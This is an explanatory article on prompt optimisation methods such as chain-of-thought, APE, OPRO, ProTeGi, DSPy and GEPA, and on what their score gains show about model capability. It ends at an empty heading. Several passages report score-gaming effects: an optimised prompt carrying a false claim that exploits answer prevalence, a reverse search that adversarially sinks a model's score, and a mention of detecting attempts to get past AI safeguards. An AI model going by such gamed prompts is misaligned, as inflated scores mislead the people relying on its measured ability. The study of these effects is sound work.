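# Prompt optimisation and what its gains show about a model's capability

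## Correctness scores, prompts and the question they raise

Prompt optimisation is the practice of repeatedly proposing, scoring and selecting prompts to raise the share of test questions that a language model answers correctly. The model stays the same, and only the text around each question changes, including the instructions, the solved examples and the rule for laying out the answer. Engineers used to do this by hand, but programs can now do it. People usually take a higher score as evidence of a more capable model, so a gain from changing only the prompt is puzzling. Either the old score understated the model's capability, the new one overstates it, or the prompt itself supplied some of what the model needed to answer correctly.

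### What goes into a score

A language model is a program that takes in a text and continues it piece by piece. How it continues the text depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Measuring a trained model doesn't change its weights, so a new prompt can affect the output only by changing the text the model receives. The model being measured is called the target model.

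In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) write the full input as P(x) = I + E + x, where I is the instructions, E is any solved examples and x is the question. From here on, "prompt" means everything except the question, and a "demonstration" is a solved example in the prompt.

An item is one test question together with a rule for counting an answer as correct. A grader applies the rule. The simplest graders accept only an exact match with the reference answer. Others are small programs, such as the one in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which took the first number in the model's answer, so that "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek had its model put maths answers in a box where a program could find them, and ran the model's computer code against test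 cases. A grader can also be a second language model. The one in *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer.

With these parts in hand, the score of a model M with a prompt p on n items is

S(M, p) = (1/n) Σ correct(M(p, xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the sum runs over the items, xᵢ is the question in item i, yᵢ is its reference answer, and M(p, xᵢ) is the text that the model produces. The grader is the function "correct", which returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or something in between where it gives partial credit. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the score will also wobble from run to run. Experimenters either switch the randomness off or repeat the question; Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked each one 25 times under every prompt.

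The score depends on both the model, M, and the prompt, p. "The model scores 74%" is shorthand for "the model scores 74% with this prompt", and the shorthand becomes misleading when somebody changes the prompt. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) make the same point about public leaderboards, where a single static prompt measures performance under one way of calling the model.

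Because p can vary, the experimenter has to choose it, which requires three separate sets of items. A search for a better prompt may use the training set, for instance as a source of demonstrations, and it uses the validation set to choose among candidate prompts. The experimenter keeps the test set out of the search and uses it once, at the end, to estimate the chosen prompt's true score. The score used to choose a prompt cannot also serve as this estimate, because picking the prompt with the highest score partly selects for luck on those items. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, Aali and colleagues kept 6,725 items for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for the test, and their search programs never used the test items.

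### Twelve points, taken apart

In a hypothetical experiment, a model answers 500 maths word problems, and a grader takes the first number in each reply as the answer. Given only the question, the model gets 310 right, or 62%. A second prompt asks the model to write out its steps and put the final number alone on the last line, and the grader now reads that line instead. The same model gets 370 right, or 74%.

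The second prompt changes two things, as prompts in real tests often do. The prompts listed in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) include one that demands only the letter of the correct option and another that asks for step-by-step thinking and then the letter on the last line. A difference in score between two such prompts is hard to interpret until the effects of each change are separated.

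The experimenter starts by reading the 190 replies that the grader marked wrong under the bare question. In 25 of them, the model gave the right answer but the grader missed it, for example because the reply said "three dozen" instead of 36 or repeated a number from the question before giving the correct total. A grader that recognised these answers would have scored the bare question 5 points higher, at 67%.

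That leaves a net gain of 7 points, or 35 items. Suppose that, with fair grading, 80 items went from wrong to right under the second prompt and 45 went from right to wrong. With so many changes in both directions, a different 500 problems could easily have given a different net gain. The standard error of the difference, a measure of its typical chance variation, is √(80 + 45 − 35²/500) / 500, or about 2.2 points. So the experimenter runs both prompts on 5,000 new problems of the same kind, again with fair grading, and finds a gap of 5 points. About 2 of the original 12 points were therefore due to the chance selection of the first 500 problems.

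The last 5 points come from problems that the model solves when it writes out the steps but not otherwise. Only these points, less than half of the gain, are evidence about what the model can do.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight demonstrations in the prompt and varied only how each one answered its question. In the ordinary version, a problem about tennis balls was followed by just the result, 11. In the new version, the demonstration showed the working first: five balls to start with, plus two cans of three, makes eleven. This change raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% without any retraining.

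Two of Wei and colleagues' control experiments help explain why writing out reasoning steps raised scores. In one, the model produced a row of dots before the answer, as many as the needed equation had characters, which gave it room to compute but no words to reason in. In the other, the reasoning came after the answer. Both scored about the same as the ordinary prompt, so the gain depended on putting the reasoning into words before answering. Small models wrote fluent but illogical chains and gained nothing; the benefit appeared only at around 100 billion weights. The researchers concluded that a score under ordinary prompting shows only the minimum a model can do, and that it can perhaps do a good deal more.

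Kojima and colleagues then dropped the demonstrations and added the sentence "Let's think step by step." An OpenAI model of the time improved from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems. When they tried other openings on MultiArith, the model scored 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", slightly worse than with no addition, and between 45.7% and 78.7% with nine phrases that encouraged reasoning. The added sentence contains no arithmetic, so it cannot have taught the model any. This is strong evidence that the weights already held much of what the model needed to reach the higher score.

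Their results also show that a measured gain can depend heavily on how the final answer is obtained for grading. They appended a short phrase for the model to complete, and tested both a version tailored to the answer format and a plain "The answer is". On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the tailored phrase gave 12.7% without reasoning and 54.8% with it, an apparent gain of 42 points. With the plain phrase, the score fell slightly, from 54.3% without reasoning to 52.3% with it. Since guessing gets about half of such questions right, the 12.7% almost certainly reflects replies that contained no readable yes or no. On a second yes-or-no task, keeping track of a coin that people flip or leave alone, reasoning raised the score by 79 points with the tailored phrase and by 34 with the plain one, from 53.8% to 87.8%. The choice of phrase therefore accounted for more than half of the larger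 gain, but not all of it.

Since then developers have trained models to reason without being asked. DeepSeek rewarded its model for correct final answers, and its score on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. This gain came from training, which changed the model's weights. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for developers, calls a request to think step by step unnecessary for models of this kind. Meincke and colleagues compared that request with a demand for a direct answer on 198 graduate-level science questions. Average gains from the step-by-step request ranged from 4.4% to 13.5% across five models without built-in reasoning. Two of the three reasoning models gained about 3%, and the other lost 3.3%. The benefit also depends on the task. The survey of more than 100 papers in *To CoT or not to CoT?* found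 large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic.

A gain is the difference between a model's scores under two prompts, and the baseline score is unreliable if the model reasons even when asked for a bare answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) covers 29 models on GSM8K. Rewording the request for a bare answer reversed 13.2% of the comparisons between models' gains, while rewording the request for step-by-step reasoning reversed only 1.7%. When the experimenters forced a bare answer instead of requesting it, rewording the request reversed only 1.3%. Most of the instability therefore came from the baseline score.

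### How much wording and layout matter

Prompt changes that add no reasoning can still change a score. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the character between demonstrations can shift accuracy by 30 points. The best-known figure comes from earlier work by Sclar and colleagues, described in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). They found formatting differences of up to 76 points in LLaMA-2-13B, a small model by present standards.

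Differences in scores between prompts can come from the grading method as well as the model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. Gemma-2's score on a set of multiple-choice science questions ranged from 25% to 90% when the grader compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. When a language model judged the written replies instead, the average was 90% and the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports a similar result from 140,000 replies by four models, in which differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on whether a program could parse the answer.

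Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of replies, and the human verdict still changed with the template at least once for 27% of the questions, so the grader does not explain everything. Average scores hide such changes because gains on some questions partly offset losses on others. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the questions themselves and tested 13 models. Scores typically moved by 5 points or less. Yet one small model had exactly the same accuracy, 16.9%, on the original wording and by majority vote across the paraphrases, even though the verdict changed on 23% of the questions.

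Thakur and colleagues report larger effects. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of its GSM8K problems as originally worded, 99.2% when one success among all the wordings was enough, and 38.2% when it had to succeed on every wording. They conclude that rewording helps weak models and hurts strong ones. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a model at 93% can gain only 7 points, and getting some twenty versions of a problem all right is hard. They also used a language model to check that the rewordings kept their meaning, and did not compare its verdicts with human judgement. Faghih and colleagues did make that comparison and found 92–98% agreement, so their smaller numbers deserve more trust.

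Newer models seem steadier, but the improvement is uneven. On counting problems in *CombEval* (2026), GPT-5.5's score fell only 0.76% when it had to answer both of two equivalent wordings correctly. But GPT-5.4 answered yes 98.7% of the time on a legal task where about half the right answers were yes, when the prompt contained demonstrations in a standard format. With a simpler prompt, it answered yes 45.5% of the time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) rightly attributes the poor result to the prompt's format rather than a limit on the model's ability.

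### Three readings of a gain

When a new prompt raises a score, it may have brought out a latent ability, one that the model already had but did not use with the old prompt. This is called elicitation. The prompt may instead have added new competence by stating a fact or spelling out a procedure that the weights lack. Or the score may overstate the improvement, because the grader reads the new answers more easily, the test items happened to suit the prompt, or someone tried many prompts and reported the one that scored highest by luck.

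These readings lead to different expectations. If the prompt elicited a latent ability, earlier tests underestimated the model, and quite different prompts might bring out the same ability. If the prompt supplied the competence, that competence should disappear when the relevant lines are removed, and it should not extend to problems those lines don't cover. If the gain comes from the measurement, it should shrink with a fairer grader or on new test items. The word "capability" raises a further problem, because it covers several different views of what counts as having an ability.

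A single gain can mix all three. One task that Wei and colleagues used was to join the last letters of the words in a name. They acknowledge that their demonstrations gave the model the whole method, which it only had to repeat with new letters, and this suggests supply. Kojima and colleagues gave a different model no demonstrations, and its score on four-word names still rose from 0.2% to 57.6% when the prompt simply asked for steps. At least some models can therefore find the method themselves, so a demonstration may teach the method to one model but only remind another of it.

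The invented example can mix them too. Of its 12 points, 5 came from unreadable answers and 2 from chance. Suppose the second prompt also included the line "a gross is 144", and some of the remaining 5 points came from problems about grosses. The prompt would have either supplied a fact the model had never learned or reminded it of one it knew but failed to apply. The score is 74% either way, so telling the two apart takes another experiment, such as asking the model directly how many a gross is.

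## How prompt optimisation searches for a better prompt

A prompt optimiser starts with a target model, a grader and some items with known answers. Its job is to find the prompt with the highest expected score:

p* = arg max over p of E[correct(M(p, x), y)]

Here E is the average over every question x and reference answer y that the task could produce, including questions nobody has written yet, and "arg max" gives the prompt p with the highest average. The model M stays fixed. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) framed the problem this way in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* and treated the instruction as a program written in English.

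Nobody can calculate that average exactly, so an optimiser estimates it from the score on a sample of items. It can't try every prompt either. Training handles a similar problem with gradients, which show the direction in which to adjust each weight. But words can't be adjusted in small steps, and companies that sell access to a model usually don't share its internal numbers. Prompt optimisers therefore work by trial and error, and they differ mainly in what the proposer, usually a language model, reads before it writes a prompt. This matters for interpreting a gain, because anything the proposer reads can end up in the prompt.

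Most of these programs look for one prompt to use on every question in a task. *Knowing How to Edit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews others that write a new prompt for each question, which suits tasks whose questions have little in common. The search's contribution is easier to see with a single prompt, because that prompt is complete before any test question arrives.

### Proposing and ranking instructions

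APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), a program by Zhou and colleagues, gives a language model five solved items and prompts it for an instruction that could have produced those answers. After collecting about 50 candidate instructions, APE scores each one on a random subset of the training items and drops the weakest. It then scores the remaining candidates on more items, dropping the weakest each time, until it can rank the last few on the full set. An optional step paraphrases the remaining candidates and ranks them again. This improved the typical candidate for about three rounds but barely changed the best one.

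On 24 small language tasks, such as forming plurals, APE's instructions reached an average accuracy of 0.810, against 0.749 for instructions written by people (both averages exclude the top and bottom quarters of scores). Zhou and colleagues also searched for a better version of "Let's think step by step". They collected questions that an OpenAI model had answered correctly with that phrase, then looked for an opening that made the same correct reasoning more likely. The best opening began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and added a clause about being sure of the right answer. It raised the GSM8K score from 40.7% to 43.0%.

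OPRO, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) described in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, also shows the proposer a list of earlier instructions with their scores, sorted from worst to best, along with a few solved items. The proposer then writes up to eight new instructions, which OPRO scores and adds to the list. The search ends when the proposer stops finding improvements or after a maximum number of rounds. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), a re-run with other models, used 100 rounds and scored each round's new instructions on 3.5% of the GSM8K training items.

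Google's PaLM 2-L scored 34.0% on GSM8K with no added instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step". OPRO found two better instructions that have little in common. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" scored 80.2%, and "Break this down" scored 79.9%. Yang and colleagues list the instructions with the highest test scores, so luck may account for a little of the lead. The best prompt for one model can be a poor choice for another. APE's winning phrase scored only 58.8% on PaLM 2-L, 13 points below "Let's think step by step", which it had beaten on the OpenAI model.

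### Written criticism

APE gives its proposer no information about why an instruction failed. ProTeGi, introduced in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023), was an early form of reflective rewriting, in which a language model reads failed attempts and rewrites the instructions. ProTeGi runs the current prompt on 64 training items and collects the errors in groups of four. It shows each group to a language model, with the correct labels, and asks for four reasons the prompt could have led to these mistakes. In separate calls, the model edits the prompt to fix each problem and paraphrases each edit twice. ProTeGi keeps the best four prompts for the next round, a procedure known as beam search.

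Scoring every candidate on every item would be expensive, so ProTeGi rations the testing. One of its rules gives the next batch of items to the candidate with the largest value of

Q(p) + c √(log t / N(p))

where Q(p) is the candidate's average score so far, N(p) is the number of items it has had, t is the number of steps taken, and c sets how much to favour candidates with little testing. A promising candidate gets more items because Q is high, and a neglected one because N is low. With 50 evaluations per prompt, this rule led to a score of 0.85 in detecting attempts to get around an AI system's safeguards, compared with 0.77 when every candidate got an equal share.

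Across four classification tasks, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by an average of 15.3%, and performance peaked after about three rounds. Some edits were bad. In one case, the model had failed to flag a question about how abusers groom children, supposedly asked for a school project, and the rewritten prompt told it to detect messages about grooming instead of attempts to break the rules. The scoring step has to catch edits like this, because the criticism can sound plausible even when it leads to the wrong task.

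*TextGrad* (2024) extends the idea to systems that call a model several times. It works backwards from the final result. At each step, a language model writes feedback on the input text, based on how the next step used that text and what criticism the next step received. *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) defines a "textual gradient" as a criticism in ordinary language. The name comes from the error signals that travel backwards through a neural network during training.

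Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested how far criticism of a prompt works like a gradient. If it does, wrong reference answers should push the prompt in the wrong direction. They replaced the training answers with wrong ones on three difficult sets of questions and found no significant loss of accuracy. Leaving the answers out caused a significant loss on only one set. On two of the three, asking a language model to improve the prompt without any data raised the score. They argue that the search mostly finds advice about format and general method, such as reasoning in steps, and rarely learns anything from a particular question. They used only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their main comparisons had 30 runs per condition, but the versions that chose prompts on a validation set had only five, too few to detect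 anything but a very large effect.

One of Melcer and colleagues' best prompts was for logic puzzles about who is lying. It included the false claim that every puzzle has a definite solution, though the correct answer is occasionally "unknown". They traced the claim to a critic model that had graded a puzzle incorrectly. When they tested the prompt section by section, the section with the false claim had the largest effect. They call this prevalence hacking, because the prompt exploits how rarely "unknown" is the right answer. The same section also included an instruction to be persistent, so the false claim may have raised the score partly by making the model work harder.

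### Demonstrations from the model's own successes

An optimiser can also keep the instructions fixed and search for better demonstrations. *DSPy* (2023) presents a software framework that generates these demonstrations with the target model. The optimiser runs the program on the training questions and keeps the full record, including any intermediate reasoning, of each attempt whose final answer passes the grader. It then tries random sets of these records as demonstrations and keeps the set with the highest validation score. This method, known as bootstrapping, needs reference answers but no worked solutions.

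GPT-3.5 scored 25.2% on the GSM8K test with a program that prompted it only for the answer, and 61.7% after two rounds of bootstrapping. The chosen demonstrations had reasoning written in the space for the answer, so the search had rediscovered chain-of-thought prompting. The grader accepted these answers because it checked only the final number. When the program prompted for reasoning from the start, the model scored 72.9% with bootstrapped demonstrations and 72.4% with demonstrations whose reasoning people had written.

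*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPRO, which searches over both instructions and demonstrations. If a program makes two model calls, and each call has ten candidate instructions and ten candidate sets of demonstrations, there are 10,000 possible combinations. MIPRO bootstraps the sets of demonstrations and has a language model write the instructions from a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some successful attempts. It then tries combinations on small random batches, using Bayesian optimisation to decide what to try next based on the results so far. A statistical model compares the better trials with the worse ones and favours choices that are more common among the better. At intervals, MIPRO fully evaluates the combination with the best average so far, and it returns the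 one with the highest score on a full evaluation.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested it on seven tasks with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and it did best on five. Good demonstrations usually helped more than good instructions. The exception was a question-answering task whose required answer format depended on whether the answer was a person, place or date. An instruction can list every such rule more easily than a few examples can show them all. On that task, better demonstrations raised the score from 6% to 10.4%, better instructions raised it to 14.6%, and both together raised it to 23.3%.

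On heart disease prediction, a yes-or-no task, demonstrations raised the score from 26.8% to 79.2%. As with StrategyQA, a starting score so far below chance probably reflects unreadable or systematically skewed replies, and fixing those probably produced a good part of the 52-point gain. On two other tasks, scores rose from 69.1% to 79.4% and from 25.3% to 39.0%, but GPT-4o, a much stronger model, produced the demonstrations in the prompt. MIPROv2, a later version, became a standard point of comparison.

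### The GEPA algorithm

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines reflective rewriting with a varied pool of prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *GEPA*. It starts with one candidate, meaning a complete set of prompts for the system, and uses training items for feedback and validation items for comparing candidates. Each round goes as follows:

1. Pick a parent from the pool.
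2. Run it on three training items. Record the whole trace of each attempt, including the reasoning, any use of tools and the result, together with written feedback from the grader.
3. Pick one prompt in the system. A language model reads that prompt, the traces and the feedback, works out what went wrong, and writes a new version.
4. Run the new candidate on the same three items, and discard it if it does no better than its parent.
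5. Otherwise, score it on the validation items and add it to the pool.

The rounds continue until the budget runs out. GEPA then returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set, which tends to overstate how well that candidate performs.

GEPA differs from a simple loop of criticism and editing in how it chooses a parent. It keeps some candidates with lower averages, because the candidate with the best average may have reached the limit of its approach, while a weaker one may handle a kind of item that the leader always gets wrong. GEPA finds the highest score that any candidate has achieved on each validation item, and keeps every candidate that matches it on at least one item. It then removes any candidate that another beats on at least one item and equals or beats on all the others. The remaining candidates form a Pareto frontier. GEPA picks a parent from this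 set at random, with better odds for candidates that are best on more items.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the Pareto rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. It raised the mean score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always developing the candidate with the best average and 5.1 for keeping the best four, as ProTeGi does. In one search with the best-average rule, the first rewrite improved the prompt, but the program used the rest of its budget without improving it further.

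GEPA can also merge two candidates with a common ancestor. Suppose a system has one prompt for writing search queries and another for summarising what the search finds. One descendant has a better query prompt than the ancestor, and another has a better summary prompt. If neither scores worse overall than the ancestor, GEPA can combine the two improved prompts in a new candidate. When both descendants have changed the same prompt, GEPA takes the version from the higher-scoring descendant.

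### One round by hand

Suppose a company wants a model to read suppliers' emails and return the date by which it must pay. The starting instruction is "Extract the payment due date." The grader accepts only an exact match with the reference answer, and its feedback gives that answer and the expected format. The model gets all three training items wrong:

| Email | Model's answer | Correct answer |
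|---|---|---|
| Invoice dated 3 March 2026, payable within 30 days | Within 30 days | 2026-04-02 |
| Please pay by 04/05/2026 | 2026-04-05 | 2026-05-04 |
| Due on 30 June 2026 | The payment is due on 30 June 2026. | 2026-06-30 |

A language model reads the attempts and the feedback and makes a diagnosis. The instruction doesn't specify a format, so the model copied a phrase in one case and wrote a sentence in another. The model also assumed that 04/05 meant 5 April, but the correct answer shows that this supplier puts the day first. And when an email gives a period rather than a date, somebody has to count the days. The rewritten instruction is:

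"Give the date by which payment is due, as YYYY-MM-DD and nothing else. Numeric dates in these emails put the day first. If the email gives a period, count the days from the invoice date."

On the same three emails, the model now gets the June and May dates right, but miscounts the 30 days and answers 3 April. The old prompt got none of the three right, so the new prompt goes on to the 40 validation emails. The old prompt got 18 of these right, or 45%. The new one gets 29 right, or 72.5%, having gained 13 and lost 2. The two losses are emails from an American supplier, which writes dates with the month first.

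GEPA keeps the old prompt because it is still the only one that gets the American emails right. A search that kept only the prompt with the best average would now discard it. The two prompts tie on 25 emails, of which both get 16 right and 9 wrong. Counting ties, the old prompt is among the best on 27 emails and the new one on 38. GEPA will therefore choose the new prompt as the next parent with a probability of 38/65, or about 58%, and the old one otherwise. If an American email turns up in a later batch, the next rewrite may add that the order depends on the sender.

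Suppose that, of the 13 emails gained, 7 had previously been answered with the right date in an unacceptable format, 3 needed the rule about putting the day first, and 3 needed the reminder to count. The first 7 show nothing new about the model's ability to find dates. The next 3 depended on a fact about these suppliers that the model couldn't have worked out from an email containing only 04/05/2026. Only the last 3 suggest an ability that the old instruction didn't bring out, and even for those, the prompt told the model which date to count from.

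### How well GEPA works

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with other methods on six tasks. Two involved finding Wikipedia articles to answer a question or check a claim, two were mathematics, one tested whether a system obeyed detailed constraints on its output, and one involved getting help from an outside model without revealing private information. The average scores were:

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
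|---|---:|---:|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 48.9 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.4 | 66.4 |

GRPO has the model attempt the same question several times, then adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. GEPA's average score was 6 points higher than GRPO's, and on HotpotQA, the question-answering task, it was 19 points higher. GEPA also needed far fewer attempts. On the output-constraints task, it found its best prompts after 678 attempts, while GRPO used 24,000. But on the AIME, GRPO scored 38% and GEPA 32%. This may be because a general instruction can only help so much with a hard and unfamiliar problem.

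GRPO learned from numerical scores, while GEPA also used explanations of what had gone wrong. The comparison shows that a prompt can be an efficient place to store what a system learns from feedback, but not that GEPA would still win if both methods had only the scores. The comparison with TextGrad, which GEPA beat by 6 points, is fairer because the researchers gave both methods the same kind of feedback and a similar budget.

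The paper's abstract gives the lead over MIPROv2 as more than 10 points, but that is true only of some individual tasks. Averaged over all six, the lead is 7.0 points with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 mini. The abstract's example is a 12-point lead on the AIME, a test of 30 questions that the model answered five times each. More than half of that lead came from MIPROv2's prompts lowering Qwen's score from 27.3% to 20%.

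GEPA's results also reverse the earlier finding that demonstrations matter more than instructions. GEPA searches over instructions alone, yet it beat a method that searches over both instructions and demonstrations. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this mainly to newer models being better at following instructions and learning from their own mistakes. Merging was less reliable, as it helped GPT-4.1 mini but reduced Qwen's average by 2.5 points.

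Some optimised prompts also help models other than the one they were developed with. Prompts that GEPA developed entirely with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0, whereas APE's phrase did not transfer as well to PaLM 2-L. GEPA's result suggests that its prompts contained information about the tasks rather than wording that happened to suit Qwen.

The researchers also ran GEPA in reverse, to find prompts that lowered the score without contradicting the task. It added trivia about honey, rivers and dolphins to an instruction about the answer format, and GPT-5 mini's score on the AIME fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's replies ended with the words "final answer" in brackets, copied from the format instruction, instead of the number. Its mathematical ability had presumably not changed.

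### What gets into the prompt

Even a search that never shows the proposer a correct answer uses the answers to rank its candidates. Ranking alone conveys little about the answers, since choosing one finished prompt out of 50 carries at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits, roughly as much as six yes-or-no answers. A proposer that reads the answers can convey much more, because it can write whatever it finds in them into the prompt.

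| Method | What the search draws on | What can enter the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| APE | Solved items and scores | A description of the task, inferred from the answers |
| OPRO | Past instructions with their scores, and solved items | The same, plus features of the wording that scored well |
| ProTeGi and TextGrad | Failed attempts and criticism, often with the correct answers | Corrections, labelling conventions, and hints about which answers are common |
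| DSPy | Attempts that passed the grader | The target model's own solutions, or those of a stronger model |
| MIPROv2 | Summaries of the data and program, successful attempts, and scores | Both instructions and demonstrations |
| GEPA | Full traces and written feedback | Facts, rules and methods for the task |

The proposer can also add information from its own training to the prompt, which may include information the target model lacks. This concern mostly disappears if the target model proposes its own prompts, though the correct answers and the feedback still come from outside the model.

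GEPA is designed to add information to the prompt. It always directs the rewriting model to pick out niche facts about the task and put them in the instruction, in case the target model has no access to them later. The feedback in the experiments was often specific. For the two Wikipedia tasks, it listed the relevant articles the system had not yet found, and for the output-constraints task, it listed the constraints the reply had broken.

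In the HotpotQA system, one part writes a second search query after reading a summary of what the first search found. The starting prompt was only an instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 mini explains that this is a second search, meant to find articles the first one missed, and that repeating the original question won't help. The starting prompt included none of this information, so part of the gain came from describing the task. The new prompt also includes an example about population figures for a parish and for the whole of Madeira, which appears to come from a training question.

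In an early experiment, Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write code for a recently introduced type of AMD chip. When the code failed, the feedback system used the error message to look up relevant passages in technical manuals, which GEPA could work into the prompt. With the original prompt and up to ten attempts at correction, GPT-4o's code used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. With a single prompt from GEPA, its code used 26.85%, even though GPT-4o looked nothing up while writing it. The model's weights were unchanged, but the prompt contained advice that drew on the manuals.

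## How correct is correct enough

With the rewritten prompt, the model got 29 of 40 dates right in the suppliers' emails. To judge whether that is enough, someone has to set three separate thresholds: when a single answer counts as correct, when a prompt is good enough to use, and how reliably the model must succeed before anyone says that it can read payment dates. A prompt can meet the second threshold without the model meeting the third. For example, a prompt that fails on every American email may still save the company money, but it doesn't support the general claim that the model can read payment dates.

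### When an answer counts as correct

Exact matching can measure things it wasn't meant to, such as whether a model stops writing once it has answered. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a model that often gave the right answer and then kept writing, so the grader marked it wrong. The model scored 25.14% on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, because a fault in its latest round of training meant it was no longer taught when to stop. Correcting the fault, with the same training data, raised the score to 66.44%.

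For numerical answers, the grader can allow a tolerance, but it may be too narrow. This happened with CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by its developers, they ran each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next run's result 95% of the time. The interval's width is proportional to the spread of the runs, so when all three gave the same number, the tolerance was zero and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, mentions an answer of 96.12 that failed because the grader expected 96.124991…. After CORE-Bench's developers regraded eight tasks and removed one that nobody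 could reproduce any more, the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 rose from 78% to 95%. Nobody had noticed most of these errors when the best systems scored about 20%.

How much error a grader should tolerate depends on what the answer is for. A company that pays a supplier a day early loses almost nothing, but one that pays a day late may face a penalty. If the right payment date is 2 April, a grader could reasonably accept 1 April and reject 3 April.

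When a language model grades the answers, someone has to choose the pass mark. Suppose it gives 60 of 100 answers five points out of five, and another 25 four points. The score is 60% with a pass mark of five and 85% with a pass mark of four. The grades may also be too generous. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends having people mark a sample of the answers and using it to correct the total:

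corrected score = model's verdict on all items + (human verdict − model's verdict on the sample)

If the grading model passes 85% of 1,000 answers, and on a random sample of 100 it passes 86 while people pass 78, the corrected score is 77%. The uncertainty in that figure must include chance variation from the sample of 100. The correction is still needed when the model and the people mostly agree. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement on numerical grades, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

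Computer code is often judged either by whether it passes a set of tests or by whether it is fit to use. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares automated test results with researchers' manual judgements of whether a project could adopt an AI system's code without substantial extra work. A leaderboard from the company Snorkel AI, which divides 36 programming problems into 196 checkpoints, shows how much a score can depend on the standard used. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solves 73.98% of the checkpoints if only the core tests have to pass, 29.59% if every test for the checkpoint has to pass, and 14.29% under a strict rule that also takes earlier checkpoints into account. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest listed effort, trails Opus 5.5 on the core tests, with 69.39%, but leads under the strict rule, with 16.33%. Chance could explain either lead,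 since they are only nine and four checkpoints, but not the gap of almost 60 points between Opus 5.5's scores under the loosest and strictest rules.

### When a prompt is good enough to use

Suppose that a wrong date costs the company L on average if nobody catches it, and that a person can check a date for h. If the prompt's true score is s, unchecked answers cost (1 − s)L per email. Checking costs h, assuming for now that the person catches and corrects every mistake. Using the answers unchecked is therefore cheaper when

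s > 1 − h/L

If a wrong answer costs £10 (L) and a check costs 50p (h), the accuracy threshold for skipping the check is 95%. If the rewritten prompt's true score is 72.5%, its unchecked answers would cost an average of £2.75 per email, so the company should pay 50p to check each one.

The company may also consider searching for a better prompt. It will always pay the cheaper of the two amounts, c(s) = min(h, (1 − s)L). A search that costs C and raises the score from s to s′ is worth running if

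N × (c(s) − c(s′)) > C

where N is the number of emails still to come. Suppose there are 10,000 emails and the search costs £600. Raising the score from 72.5% to 90% saves nothing, because the company would still check every email. Raising it to 97% cuts the cost from 50p to 30p per email and saves £2,000. If the search will either reach 97% or fail completely, it is worth running when the chance of success is above 30%. A prompt that only just passed 95% wouldn't repay the search, which breaks even at 95.6%.

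These results depend heavily on checkers catching every mistake. If they miss a fraction m of the mistakes, checking costs h + m(1 − s)L per email and the threshold becomes 1 − h/((1 − m)L). With m = 20%, the threshold falls to 93.75%. Raising the score from 72.5% to 90% is now worthwhile, because fewer mistakes reach the checker and so fewer get past. The cost drops from £1.05 to 70p per email, which saves £3,500 in total.

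If most of the remaining mistakes are in emails from American suppliers, the company could also have a person check only those emails.

### Showing that a prompt meets the target

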